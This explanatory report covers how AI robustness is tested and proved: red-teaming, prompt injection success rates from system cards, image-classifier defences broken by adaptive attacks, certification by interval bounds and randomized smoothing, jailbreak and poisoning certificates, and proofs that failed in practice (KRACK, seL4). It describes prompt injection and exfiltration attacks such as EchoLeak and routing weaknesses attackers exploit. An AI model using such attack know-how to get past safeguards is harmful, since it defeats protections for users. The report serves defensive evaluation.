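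Attackers can also learn from their failures, and so succeed more often than they would if each attempt were independent. But each attempt gives the defender another chance to notice the attack. Limiting the number of attempts, or raising an alarm after the tenth suspicious email from one sender, can therefore reduce the risk even if the model is still as easy to deceive.

### What red-teaming proves

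A red team is a group of people or programs that plays the attacker. If it makes a system fail, that proves the system has a weakness, and the developer can usually confirm this by repeating the attack. If it finds nothing, the system may be strong, but the team may also have lacked time, skill or access. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra made the same point about ordinary software more than fifty years ago when he said that testing can show that bugs exist but never that there are none.

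A developer can plant a few flaws in advance, such as a backdoor in a copy of the model, to make a red team's failure to find problems more informative. A team that misses most of the planted flaws has probably missed others.

Another option is to estimate the total number of weaknesses by hiring two teams that do not talk to each other. If each finds ten weaknesses and eight are the same, a standard estimate puts the total at 10 × 10 / 8, or about 12. If only one is the same, the estimate is 100. The method assumes that all weaknesses are equally easy to find. In practice both teams tend to find the easy ones, so the true total is probably higher than the estimate. A real attacker may also try something that neither team thought of.

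Some red-teaming is now automated. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a model that the company trained to find weaknesses in its other models because human red-teaming could not keep pace. The company also reports that its latest models had already "saturated" commonly used robustness tests, meaning that they score so well that the tests no longer distinguish a good model from a better one. A near-perfect score on such a test may therefore show only that the test is outdated.

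### How image classifiers lost their reported robustness

Research on image classifiers has the longest record of defences that passed their designers' tests and then failed tests by others. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) recall in *The Attacker Moves Second* that variants of simple, known attacks regularly broke defences published at top conferences.

In the best-known case, from 2018, Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined nine defences that ICLR, a leading conference, had just accepted. Seven of them interfered with the calculation an attacker uses to decide which pixels to change. A defence can make that calculation useless, for example by adding random steps, even though images that fool the model still exist just as close to the originals. The attack then fails, and the designers count the defence as a success. The three researchers used methods that worked around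 this obstacle and broke six of the seven defences completely and one partly. Adversarial training, in the form Mądry and colleagues had proposed, was one of the two defences without this problem.

After this, researchers expected the designers of a defence to attack it themselves, with methods suited to its mechanism. This was good advice but hard to follow. In 2020 Florian Tramèr and colleagues got around thirteen more published defences, whose designers had tried to follow it. Designers have a reason to stop searching for attacks early, since every successful attack makes their paper harder to publish. They may also be less skilled at attacking than specialists.

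In 2020, Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein introduced AutoAttack, a standard suite of four attacks that run without manual tuning. It removed much of the designers' choice in how to test their defences. One of the four attacks only queries the model, so it still works when a defence has disrupted the usual calculation. An image counts as correctly classified only if all four attacks fail on it. Croce and Hein applied the suite to more than 50 published models. In all cases but one, they measured lower robustness than the original papers had reported, often by more than ten percentage points.

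AutoAttack is the set of attacks behind the RobustBench ranking. It made results comparable and exposed many weak defences with little effort, but it is a fixed list, and a defence may happen to resist these attacks but not others. Any accuracy it measures is therefore an upper limit. The top CIFAR-10 model classifies 73.71% of attacked images correctly, and the best possible attack could lower that share but not raise it.

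Defences for language models have followed the same pattern. When Nasr and colleagues tested twelve published defences against adaptive attackers, attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, although the majority had originally reported near-zero attack success rates. No equivalent of AutoAttack existed to catch this earlier. Programs that need little computation find adversarial images better than any person can, but in 2025 skilled people were still better than programs at deceiving language models.

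### Results for deployed models

Developers often release a model with a system card, a document that includes safety test results. The most useful cards break these results down. VentureBeat reported from the February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6 that all 200 prompt injection attempts failed in a coding environment. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, 17.8% of single attempts succeeded, and the rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. Extra safeguards lowered the 200-attempt rate to 57.1%. A company that read only the coding result would have badly underestimated the risk of an assistant that clicks through websites.

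In its September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic reports several prompt injection tests with different attackers. The table compares that model with Claude Opus 5. All results are without the "probes" that Anthropic uses in many products to check incoming material for planted instructions.

| Test | What the attacker had to work with | Attempts per scenario | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Fable 5.1 |
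|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed list of attacks, 37 scenarios | Practice on other models in public competitions | Up to 15 | 4.8% chance of success within 15 attempts | 1.0% |
| Coding, 40 scenarios | Practice on the same scenarios with earlier Claude models | 200 | 2.68% of attempts, 27 scenarios | 9.26%, 31 scenarios |
| Coding, stronger attacker | The same scenarios, with longer and more varied training | 200 | 90.93% of attempts, all 40 scenarios | 56.87%, 38 scenarios |
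| Graphical interface, 14 scenarios | Practice on the same scenarios | 200 | 0.18% of attempts, one scenario | 0.07%, two scenarios |
| Web browser, 110 scenarios | Attacks developed on Claude Opus 4.7 | 10 | 2.09% of attempts, seven scenarios | 2.64%, ten scenarios |

The two coding rows use the same 40 scenarios and number of attempts, and differ only in the attacker, a program built by Gray Swan. With the stronger attacker, the success rate against Opus 5 rose from 2.68% to 90.93%. The lower figure correctly measured what one attacker could do, but treating it as a property of the model would have underestimated the stronger attacker's success rate by a factor of more than 30. With the probes switched on, the stronger attacker still succeeded in 18.21% of attempts on Opus 5 and 12.80% on Fable 5.1.

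Anthropic regards the stronger attacker as a stress test, because real attackers usually do not know the system they will face and risk detection if they keep trying. This reasoning is fair for a company's custom-built agent but less convincing for a widely sold email assistant, which an attacker can buy and practise on for weeks, as the threat model at the start of this report assumes. Such an attacker would still not know what the victim's mailbox contains, so the realistic figure probably lies between the two rows, but the tests do not show where.

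The card also shows why testers should attack the whole system. When a filter suspects that a request to Fable 5.1 involves hacking, the software passes it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. In the test with the stronger attacker, this happened to about 64% of requests. Every successful attack went through the older model, and none succeeded in the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. The filter, meant to prevent the system from helping hackers, had made it more vulnerable to these attacks. A developer who tested only the new model could have reported that no attacks succeeded, even though the success rate against the full product was above 50%.

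Even the figures for a single model differ between reports. In its July 2026 card for Opus 5, Anthropic reported a success rate of 0.56% for the weaker coding attacker, with 13 scenarios broken. In the September test, these figures rose to 2.68% and 27 scenarios, probably in large part because the test included the hand-over to the older model, which answered 57% of Opus 5's requests. On the fixed list of attacks, the chance of success within 15 attempts rose from 2.0% to 4.8% after Gray Swan added new scenarios and attacks.

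People tend to read test results most generously when no attack succeeds. The July card reported no successful attack on Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios, and The Decoder published an article titled *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. By the rule of three, that result is compatible with a failure rate of up to 2.3%, even if the scenarios represent real attacks well. In September, attacks succeeded in seven of 110 browser scenarios when Anthropic switched off the safeguards around Opus 5, and in none with the strongest safeguards on. This is strong evidence that the safeguards help against attacks of this kind, which is very useful for a buyer to know.

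Comparisons between companies are harder. On the fixed list, attacks succeeded within 15 attempts 9.2% of the time against Gemini 3.7 Flash, the most robust model from another developer, and between 24% and 53% of the time against most others. Gray Swan tested those models through their public interfaces, which may include additional safeguards. *OpenAI：GPT-6在面对越狱攻击时表现出更强的抵御能力*, an article by 鲍 for a Chinese financial news site, reports October 2026 scores on indirect prompt injection of 97.13% for GPT-6 Sol and 95.80% for GPT-6 Luna. These scores cannot be compared with Anthropic's figures unless the number of attempts is known. If 97.13% is the share of single attempts that fail, at least one of 100 independent attempts would succeed about 95% of the time. OpenAI also used its GPT-Red method both to train the models and in these tests, and a model may resist an attack method it was trained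 against better than a new one.

Claude Opus 5.5 has since followed Opus 5, and it did about as well or better on every prompt injection test in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). Fable 5.2 replaced Fable 5.1 in November. A buyer who relies on a system card therefore has to check that it describes the version on sale.

### What a good test report contains

A reader should be able to work out from a test report which attackers the system has withstood, and for how long. That takes the following information:

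- **The system.** The report should give the exact version, the permissions the system had, and which safeguards were on. If some requests go to another model, the testers should include it and report its results separately.
- **What counted as a failure.** The reader needs to know how the testers scored the answers, including whether they counted disguised leaks.
- **The attackers.** The reader needs to know who they were, who paid them, what they knew, how long they had, and whether they could adapt their attacks to this version. "Experts tested the system" leaves all of this open.
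- **The choice of tests.** The developer should disclose whether it trained or adjusted the system on the same scenarios, and how closely they resemble the intended use.
- **The raw counts.** "Two of 2,800 attempts, in two of 14 scenarios" is more informative than "0.07%", because readers can calculate their own bounds and see that the sample of scenarios is small.
- **Success over time.** If the attackers were still finding new weaknesses on the last day, a longer test would have found more.
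- **Ordinary performance.** The report should state how many legitimate tasks the system completed with the same settings.
- **Known weaknesses and an expiry rule.** The developer should list the attacks that still work, describing them in public only as far as is safe, and name the changes that would make a new test necessary.

For the email assistant, a summary might state that two outside testers had a copy of version 3.1, full documentation and two weeks. With all safeguards on, they made 200 attempts on each of 40 test mailboxes and extracted a planted document in 12 of the 8,000 attempts. All 12 successes came from three mailboxes in the last three days. A buyer could see from this that the attacks failed on 37 of the 40 mailboxes, that the testers were still improving when their time ran out, and that a third week of testing would have been worth paying for.

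## What can a mathematical proof of robustness establish?

A proof can cover every input in a stated region, including inputs that nobody has thought to test. Such a region is too large to check one input at a time. If an attacker may make each pixel of a 224 × 224 greyscale scan up to two grey levels lighter or darker, the number of possible altered scans has about 35,000 digits. A verifier, a program that searches for proofs about neural networks, analyses all of them at once.

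### Local robustness

The property that researchers most often try to prove is local robustness. If f(x) is the label a model gives to an input x, the model is locally robust at x for a distance ε if

f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ within distance ε of x.

A robustness certificate is a proof that a model gives the same label to every input within a distance ε of a given input. It is local, so a certificate for one patient's scan does not cover the next patient's. It also does not prove that the label is right, since a model can give the same wrong label throughout that region. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) therefore uses a stricter definition, which requires the correct label to get the highest score everywhere within ε.

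Researchers mostly measure distance in one of two ways. The ℓ∞ distance ("L-infinity") is the largest change to any single pixel. The ℓ2 distance is ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each pixel. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, turning one black pixel white is a distance of 1 on both measures. Changing every pixel of a 224 × 224 scan by 0.01 is a distance of only 0.01 in ℓ∞, but 2.24 in ℓ2. The second change is therefore smaller than the first in ℓ∞ but larger in ℓ2, so a certified distance means little unless the vendor says which measure it used.

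Both measures are mathematically convenient but leave out much of what happens to real images. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), a report on a workshop for the US National Science Foundation organised by Rajeev Alur, criticises such threat models as narrow and artificial, because disturbances in practice come from rain, fog or people modifying the scene.

To prove local robustness, a verifier must show that the margin stays above zero for every allowed change to the input, so that the classifier's answer cannot change. The margin is the score of the correct label minus the highest score of any other label. For the chest-scan classifier, it could be the tumour score minus the threshold for counting a scan as suspicious.

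### Interval bounds on a small network

The simplest way to bound the margin is to work out a range for every number in the network, layer by layer. A network with two inputs and two hidden units is enough to show how this works. Each hidden unit applies a function called ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

margin = h₁ + h₂ − 0.5

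For the input (1, 0.5), both hidden units and the margin equal 0.5. If an attacker can change each input by up to ε, h₁ is lowest when x₁ is smallest and x₂ is largest. For ε = 0.1, this minimum is 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3. The other ranges follow in the same way.

| Quantity | Range for ε = 0.1 | Range for ε = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.9 to 1.1 | 0.85 to 1.15 |
| x₂ | 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.35 to 0.65 |
| h₁ | 0.3 to 0.7 | 0.2 to 0.8 |
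| h₂ | 0.3 to 0.7 | 0.2 to 0.8 |
| Margin | 0.1 to 0.9 | −0.1 to 1.1 |

For ε = 0.1 the margin is at least 0.1, which proves that no allowed change alters the answer. For ε = 0.15 the method shows only that the margin is at least −0.1, so an allowed change might or might not alter the answer.

The network is in fact robust in both cases. Both hidden units stay positive, so ReLU changes nothing and the margin simplifies to 2x₁ − 1.5. Its true minimum is 0.3 for ε = 0.1 and 0.2 for ε = 0.15. The interval method misses this because it treats the two hidden units separately, using x₂ = 0.65 for the lowest h₁ and x₂ = 0.35 for the lowest h₂, although no single input has both values. In a network with many layers, such errors build up.

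Interval bounds are sound, meaning that they never certify a false property, but they are incomplete, meaning that they fail to prove some true ones. When a proof fails, the user cannot tell from the result whether the property is false. For ε = 0.3, the lower bound on the margin is −0.5, and this time the network is vulnerable, since the input (0.7, 0.5) gives a margin of −0.1. The method returns "not proved" for both ε = 0.15 and ε = 0.3.

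### Tighter bounds and branch-and-bound

One remedy is to track where each number came from. For ε = 0.15, write x₁ = 1 + 0.15a and x₂ = 0.5 + 0.15b, where a and b each range from −1 to 1. Then h₁ = 0.5 + 0.15a − 0.15b and h₂ = 0.5 + 0.15a + 0.15b. When the verifier adds them, b cancels out. The margin is 0.5 + 0.3a, which is at least 0.2, the true minimum. Regions described this way are called zonotopes. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) covers intervals, zonotopes and polyhedra, and warns that all such methods can make "stupid mistakes" when they overestimate the possible values too much.

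Errors remain when the input to a ReLU can be either negative or positive, because the function bends at zero. The verifier encloses the function between two straight lines. If the input z runs from −1 to 3, the upper line is 0.75z + 0.75. At z = 0, this line allows an output of 0.75, although the true output is zero. The lower line can have any slope between 0 and 1, and good verifiers adjust thousands of these slopes to raise the final bound on the margin.

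If the bounds are still too loose, the verifier can divide the problem into smaller ones, a technique called branch-and-bound. The interval proof that failed for ε = 0.15 succeeds once the verifier splits the range of x₂ at 0.5. In the lower half, from 0.35 to 0.5, h₁ is at least 0.35 and h₂ is at least 0.2, so the margin is at least 0.05. In the upper half, the two lower bounds swap and the margin is again at least 0.05. Every allowed input lies in one of the halves, so these interval bounds prove that the network is robust.

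When a part remains unproved, the verifier splits it again or searches it for an actual counterexample. In large networks it usually splits by whether a particular ReLU's input is positive or negative. A verifier that handles every case this way is complete, meaning that with enough time it settles every property it is given. But 20 undecided ReLUs allow about a million combinations, and De Palma (2026) notes in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* that the worst-case running time grows exponentially with the size of the network.

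### Randomized smoothing

Another approach avoids analysing the network's internal calculations and relies on a vote. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the strongest possible guarantee for it. The method works with any classifier, however large:

1. Choose a noise level σ.
2. Make many copies of the image and add fresh random noise to every pixel of each copy. The noise follows a normal distribution (the bell curve) with standard deviation σ.
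3. Run the classifier on every copy. The most frequent answer is the answer of a new, "smoothed" classifier.
4. Let pA be the probability that the original classifier gives this answer for a noisy copy, and pB the probability of the runner-up. The smoothed classifier then gives the same answer for every image within an ℓ2 distance of less than

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the average. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28 because a normally distributed number has a 90% chance of falling below the point 1.28 standard deviations above its average. By symmetry, Φ⁻¹(0.1) is about −1.28. With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, the radius is 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64. An attacker could change one pixel by 64% of the brightness range, or 100 pixels by 6% each, without changing the answer.

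The formula works because an attacker who shifts the image also shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies, and after a short shift the new cloud largely overlaps the old one. Cohen and colleagues asked which classifier would lose the most votes from such a shift, given that it starts with a share of pA. The worst one divides the space of images with a flat boundary at right angles to the shift. When there are two possible answers, its share of votes after a shift of length d is

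Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − d/σ),

where Φ converts a position on the bell curve back into a probability. In the example, a shift of 0.5 reduces the share from 90% to 61%, so the answer stays the same. At 0.64 the share reaches 50% and the vote could tip. Cohen and colleagues also proved that for any longer shift, some classifier with the same pA and pB would change its answer. Nobody can therefore certify a larger radius without knowing more about the classifier.

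#### Why the certificate comes with a confidence level

The theorem is exact, but nobody can calculate pA exactly for a large network. In experiments, Cohen and colleagues first used 100 noisy copies to guess the most frequent answer. They then used 100,000 new copies to find a lower bound for pA with 99.9% confidence, and subtracted it from one to get an upper bound for pB. Each certified radius therefore has up to a 0.1% chance of being too large because the noise samples were unrepresentative. A hospital that certifies 100,000 scans a year should expect up to 100 such errors, though each would matter only if someone attacked that scan.

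More copies give a larger radius for the same share of votes. With σ = 0.5, if 90 of 100 copies get the same answer, the certified radius at 99.9% confidence is about 0.38. If 90,000 of 100,000 do, it is about 0.63. Even if all 100,000 copies agree, the radius cannot exceed about 1.9, because a tiny chance of a different answer can't be ruled out.

Certifying one photograph from ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 classes, took 110 seconds. Getting an answer without a radius took 0.15 seconds, because 100 copies were enough. The method abstains when the vote is too close, which happened for 12% of photographs with 100 copies and 1% with 10,000. An attacker can provoke abstentions, so the hospital would need to send those scans to a radiologist.

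Noise also makes images harder to classify. In 2019, Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of ImageNet photographs as correctly classified within a radius of 0.5, using a smoothed classifier that got 67% right without an attack. A radius of 3 required four times as much noise, and the certified share fell to 12% and accuracy without an attack to 44%. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues later certified 71% at a radius of 0.5 by using an image-generating model to remove most of the noise before classification. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) builds on this approach with a classifier that gets 88.6% of ordinary photographs right. Smoothing researchers have thus been able to use better general-purpose models as they appeared, which is harder with methods that analyse every unit.

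### What can verifiers handle?

The best comparison of verifiers is an annual competition. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the results for thirteen tools, which had to prove or disprove given properties of neural networks within time limits. A correct proof or valid counterexample earned ten points, and a wrong answer lost 150. The main track had 24 sets of problems, up from 16 the year before (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*).

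The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, or 94%, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. It combines lines of adjustable slope with branch-and-bound and runs on graphics processors. Vibecheck came second with 3,108. Two researchers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code.

The 94% depends heavily on which problems people submitted. The table shows α,β-CROWN's results on six of the sets.

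| Task | Size of network (parameters) | What the verifier had to settle | Problems settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advising aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision | 13,000 | Whether the advice meets set conditions across ranges of flight situations | 186 of 186 |
| Recognising ImageNet photographs (VGG-16) | 138 million | Whether the label survives small changes to anything from one pixel to all of them | 18 of 18 |
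| Recognising objects indoors | 0.5 to 7.4 million | Whether the label survives tiny camera movements, such as a hundredth of a millimetre | 99 of 100 |
| Sorting small photographs into 200 classes | 3.6 million | Whether the label survives small changes to every pixel | 177 of 200 |
| Sorting small photographs with a vision transformer | About 70,000 | Whether the label survives changes of up to 1/255 to every pixel | 123 of 200 |
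| Sorting small photographs with networks trained to be provable | Not listed | Whether the label survives changes of 1/255 to 8/255 to every pixel | 38 of 60 |

Verifiers originally took days on some of the aircraft problems and never finished others, but three tools now solve all of them within a limit of about two minutes each. The networks in these problems have only five inputs, which makes complete coverage much easier than it is for images.

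α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties of VGG-16, the largest network in the competition. But these are only 18 test cases, and a vendor would need many times more to estimate how often a classifier withstands attack. The indoor problems show that certificates can cover something more meaningful than independent pixel changes, although the movements are far smaller than a real robot's.

How hard a network is to verify depends on more than its size. The two vision transformers are about 2,000 times smaller than VGG-16, but they use more complicated functions than ReLU, and their submitters had removed the images that were easy to certify. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 images. Since the set also leaves out images with known counterexamples, it gives little chance to catch a false proof. Language models use the same basic design as these transformers, and the large ones have billions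 of parameters.

### Certified accuracy

Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a model classifies correctly and for which a verifier proves that no allowed change alters the answer. It is a lower limit on the model's true accuracy under the worst allowed attack, whereas accuracy under AutoAttack is an upper limit. One network that Melis and colleagues trained on the small CIFAR-10 images has a certified accuracy of 65.08% for changes of up to 2/255 per pixel, and it classifies 68.39% correctly under AutoAttack. Its true accuracy under attack on those images must lie between the two figures, while an attack test alone would establish only the upper limit.

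The table gives the highest certified accuracies that Melis et al. and Ladner et al. report for standard image sets, along with the same networks' ordinary accuracies.

| Image set | Allowed change per pixel | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.1 | 99.25% | 98.53% | Melis and colleagues |
| MNIST | 0.3 | 98.85% | 93.98% | Melis and colleagues |
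| CIFAR-10 (ten classes) | 2/255 | 83.54% | 66.04% | Ladner and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 54.84% | 40.39% | Melis and colleagues |
| TinyImageNet (200 classes) | 1/255 | 41.89% | 28.35% | Ladner and colleagues |

Proving robustness is a nearly solved problem for images of digits, but for photographs it still means a large loss of accuracy. For changes of up to 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the best certified network is about 39 percentage points less accurate on ordinary pictures than the top model in the RobustBench ranking, and its certified accuracy is about 33 points below that model's accuracy under attack. Adversarial training has held up well against new attacks since 2017, so most of this gap probably reflects the limits of proof methods rather than undiscovered attacks. A buyer who needs a proof would still have to accept the less accurate model.

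#### Training a network to be provable

Adversarially trained networks are harder to fool but still hard to verify. Melis and colleagues ran the verifier α,β-CROWN on such networks for up to 1,000 seconds per image, and it certified none of the first ten images for any network. They put the certified accuracy at about zero, although zero out of ten is compatible with a true certified accuracy of up to 26% for a given network.

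Certified training addresses this by using the bounds during training. The developer calculates interval bounds for each training image and adjusts the network to improve the worst margin those bounds allow. In the small example above, this would discourage the network from relying on values of x₂ that cancel out later. Surprisingly, the loose interval bounds work better here than tighter ones. De Palma attributes this to the loose bounds changing more smoothly when the network is adjusted slightly.

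Training on interval bounds alone costs a lot of ordinary accuracy, so current methods combine them with adversarial training. Melis and colleagues minimise

(1 − α) × adversarial loss + α × interval loss,

where α sets the balance, and the adversarial part teaches the new network to imitate an adversarially trained one. On CIFAR-10 with changes of up to 2/255, this raised certified accuracy from 55.99% with interval training alone to 65.08%, and ordinary accuracy from 67.49% to 79.21%. The adversarially trained network it imitated still did better on ordinary pictures, with 88.67%. Reducing α improves both ordinary and certified accuracy up to a point, after which the verifier suddenly succeeds on far fewer images.

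Certified accuracy depends on how easy a network is to verify as well as how robust it is. Ladner and colleagues list two networks trained on CIFAR-10 to withstand changes of up to 2/255. The wider network has a lower certified accuracy, 60.28% against 66.04%, but the verifier ran out of time on 14.33% of images for the wider network and 6.58% for the other. If both networks were robust on all of those images, the wider one would reach 74.6% and the other 72.6%. The wider network may well be the more robust of the two, but a purchaser who compared only certified accuracy would reject it.

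### Certificates for language models

Text consists of separate characters and words, so it cannot change by tiny amounts as an image can. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) points out that the bell-curve noise used in randomized smoothing is not well defined for text. Researchers have instead randomly deleted or replaced parts of the text.

Randomly deleting words can yield a proof of robustness. Say an attacker can replace any five words of a 100-word message. The software makes many copies of the message, keeps ten random words in each, and has a classifier label each copy as spam or not. The majority label wins. About 58% of the copies contain none of the attacker's words. If the classifier labelled 95% of the copies of the original message correctly, it will still label at least 53% correctly after the attack, even if it gets every copy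 with a replaced word wrong, so the majority label stays correct. However, the classifier has to recognise spam from ten scattered words, and few other tasks can be done with so much of the input missing.

*CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) certifies language models against attackers who replace words with synonyms. The paper reports that earlier methods certified only small changes and took a lot of computation. Its method filters out random variants whose meaning differs too much from the original, so it can certify larger changes with less computation.

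Other certificates depend on assumptions about the attack. SmoothLLM randomly alters characters in several copies of a prompt and follows the majority of the answers. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) describes it as the first formal certificate against jailbreaks. SmoothLLM's proof assumes that an attack always fails once at least k of its characters have changed. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* replaces this with the weaker assumption that such an attack fails with a certain probability, which the developer estimates from data. The new assumption is plausible for attacks made of meaningless strings of characters, which break easily. But a persuasive request in plain English can survive many typing errors, so the certificate would not apply to it.

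The VNN-COMP competition includes a text problem that verifiers can settle. A language model first turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers. A network of about 4,000 parameters then classifies the sentence, for instance by whether the user is asking if they are talking to a robot. The researchers rephrased each sentence in several ways and drew the smallest box around the resulting points. The verifier had to prove that the network gives the right answer everywhere in the box, or find a counterexample. α,β-CROWN settled all 1,080 cases and found counterexamples in 662, though a counterexample may be a point that no actual sentence produces. The proofs also don't cover the language model that produces the numbers, so a new rephrasing could land outside the box.

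Certificates against poisoning are a separate line of work. The vote among 21 models, each trained on one hospital's scans, provides such a certificate, since a majority of 13 to 8 holds even if an attacker tampers with the data of any two hospitals. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) extends these guarantees from classifiers to models that write text, including agents that call tools. The guarantees cover tampering with the training data, but not malicious emails that arrive later.

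For the email assistant, certificates that cover only small changes to an input don't address the main threat. The sender of the EchoLeak email wrote the whole message and had no reason to keep it close to a harmless one. Proofs about the software around the model are more useful. For example, by checking a program's possible paths, CaMeLoT can establish that no message leaves the company without the owner's approval, whatever the email contains, if the rules and the checking software are correct.

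### A certificate for the chest-scan classifier

A vendor could certify a set of test scans and report the results. The most useful figure would be certified recall, the share of tumours that the classifier finds and provably keeps finding under any allowed change. It would also reveal a classifier that always answers "no tumour", because that classifier's certified recall would be zero. If the vendor certified 240 of 300 test scans with tumours, certified recall would be exactly 80% on those scans. Each proof applies only to the scan it covers, so the figure for future patients at similar hospitals would be a statistical estimate, roughly 75% to 84%.

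The hospital could also run the verifier on each new scan. This can be useful even if the scan was altered before it reached the classifier. If the classifier gives the same answer everywhere within ε of the scan it received, and the original lies within ε of that scan, then the original would have got the same answer. The hospital would know, without having the original, that no alteration of that size had changed the result. It could send uncertified scans straight to a radiologist. An insider who tried to hide a tumour and only managed to make the scan uncertifiable would draw attention to it.

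How large ε can be depends on the method. To promise that changing any pixels of a 224 × 224 scan by up to 1% of the brightness range does not alter the answer, a vendor using randomized smoothing would have to certify an ℓ2 distance of 2.24. Even if 99% of noisy copies got the same answer, this would require noise with a standard deviation of 96% of the brightness range, which would probably hide a faint tumour. The radius of 0.64 from the earlier example would cover a 6% change to every pixel in a 10 × 10 patch, but if the attacker changed all pixels in the scan equally, it would cover a change of less than one grey level per pixel. A branch-and-bound verifier suits the 1% promise better, but the vendor would probably have to train a smaller network for it and accept more mistakes on ordinary scans.

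Researchers have begun to apply certificates to medical images. *Certification of Deep Learning Models for Medical Image Segmentation* (2023) uses randomized smoothing for models that outline structures in an image. *CalCErt* (2026) deals with confidence calibration, or how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. This matters for the chest-scan classifier if the hospital sorts scans by score. A faint change to a scan could move a patient from third to fortieth place on the radiologist's list without violating an ordinary certificate, because the score would still be above the threshold. The vendor could instead certify a range for each score, which interval bounds already provide, and the hospital could sort scans by the top of that range.

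## How can a system be broken although its proof is correct?

A proof shows that a property follows from stated assumptions about a mathematical model. An attacker works on the real system and can succeed wherever the system differs from the model, even if the proof is correct. The specification may leave out something important, an assumption may be false, the running program may not match the model, or the property may be too narrow for the way people use the system. All four have happened, and some of the best-documented cases come from ordinary software, where engineers have used proofs for longer than in AI.

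### Two secure halves of a Wi-Fi protocol

The WPA2 protocol encrypts traffic on Wi-Fi networks. When a laptop joins a network, it exchanges four messages with the router, and both derive the same new key. The laptop then encrypts each packet with the key and a counter that goes up by one every time. It must never use the same counter value twice with the same key, because an eavesdropper could then often work out what the packets contain.

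Researchers had proved both the handshake and the encryption secure. A 2005 analysis showed that the four-message handshake produces a secret key even if an attacker tampers with the messages. Other proofs showed that the encryption is secure, provided the counter never repeats. *Key Reinstallation Attacks* (2017) noted that, apart from password guessing, nobody had found an attack on the handshake in over a decade.

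In 2017 Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens showed that an attacker within radio range could still decrypt the traffic. If the router gets no confirmation of its second message to the laptop, it sends that message again. A laptop that received the message twice installed the same key twice and reset the counter to zero each time, which their attack, called KRACK, exploited. The key stayed secret, as the 2005 analysis had shown, but the counter values repeated, so the condition behind the encryption proofs no longer held. The cryptographer Matthew Green concluded in *Falling through the KRACKs* (2017) that apparently nobody had studied the two halves together, although people had studied each one closely.

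A more thorough proof of the same properties would not have revealed the weakness that KRACK exploits. *Modelling of 802.11 4-Way Handshake Attacks and Analysis of Security Properties* (2020) tested models of the handshake against the security properties that the Wi-Fi standard requires, and the models open to KRACK violated none of them. The analysis exposed the weakness only when the paper added a further property, and enforcing that property stopped the attacks.

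The repair took several attempts. Vanhoef and Piessens proposed countermeasures, and the IEEE, which publishes the standard, adopted a slightly different one. In 2018 the two researchers got around both. Cremers, Kiesl and Medinger then built the first model detailed enough to reproduce the attacks, in *A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11's WPA2* (2020). The model covers the handshake, the encryption and features that seem unrelated to security, such as a power-saving sleep mode. They used it to prove that some of the later countermeasures are sufficient. The proof covers the design, so a manufacturer can still make a mistake when implementing it in software.

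The developer of an email assistant could make the same kind of omission by proving only that no email leaves the company without the owner's approval. EchoLeak carried data out in the web address of an image, so it would not have broken this rule. A rule that no confidential text leaves by any route would be better, but someone would then have to list every route.

### Assumptions that turn out to be false

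The kernel is the core of an operating system, the part that keeps programs from interfering with each other. seL4 is a small kernel whose developers proved in 2009 that its roughly 7,500 lines of C code do what its specification requires. According to the seL4 project, this rules out whole classes of common programming errors. The project's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what it has not proved. The table gives the main entries.

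| What the proofs take for granted | What could go wrong |
|---|---|
| About 340 lines of low-level code, in the version for ARM processors, are correct | A mistake in code that starts and ends the kernel's work |
| About 1,200 lines of start-up code are correct | The kernel starts in a state that the proof does not cover |
| Devices with direct access to memory behave properly | A faulty device overwrites the kernel |
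| The hardware works as the model predicts | Somebody has tampered with it, or a cosmic ray changes the memory |
| The model includes every channel through which secrets can leak | A program infers a secret from how long something takes |

The last assumption applies only to the confidentiality proof, and the developers acknowledge that it is false. Their proof does not cover leaks through timing.

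Such leaks became a serious problem in January 2018. To save time, processors guess which instructions come next and carry them out early. If the guess is wrong, the processor discards the results, but on many chips this leaves traces that another program can detect. Two attacks, Meltdown and Spectre, used these traces to read data that the operating system was supposed to keep private. According to Trustworthy Systems' *Crisis* (2018), a post by the group that develops seL4, Meltdown affected seL4 like other operating systems, and the kernel was also vulnerable to Spectre. The group prepared a patch against Meltdown that noticeably slowed the system. The kernel could not prevent one variant of Spectre, so developers had to change their own programs.

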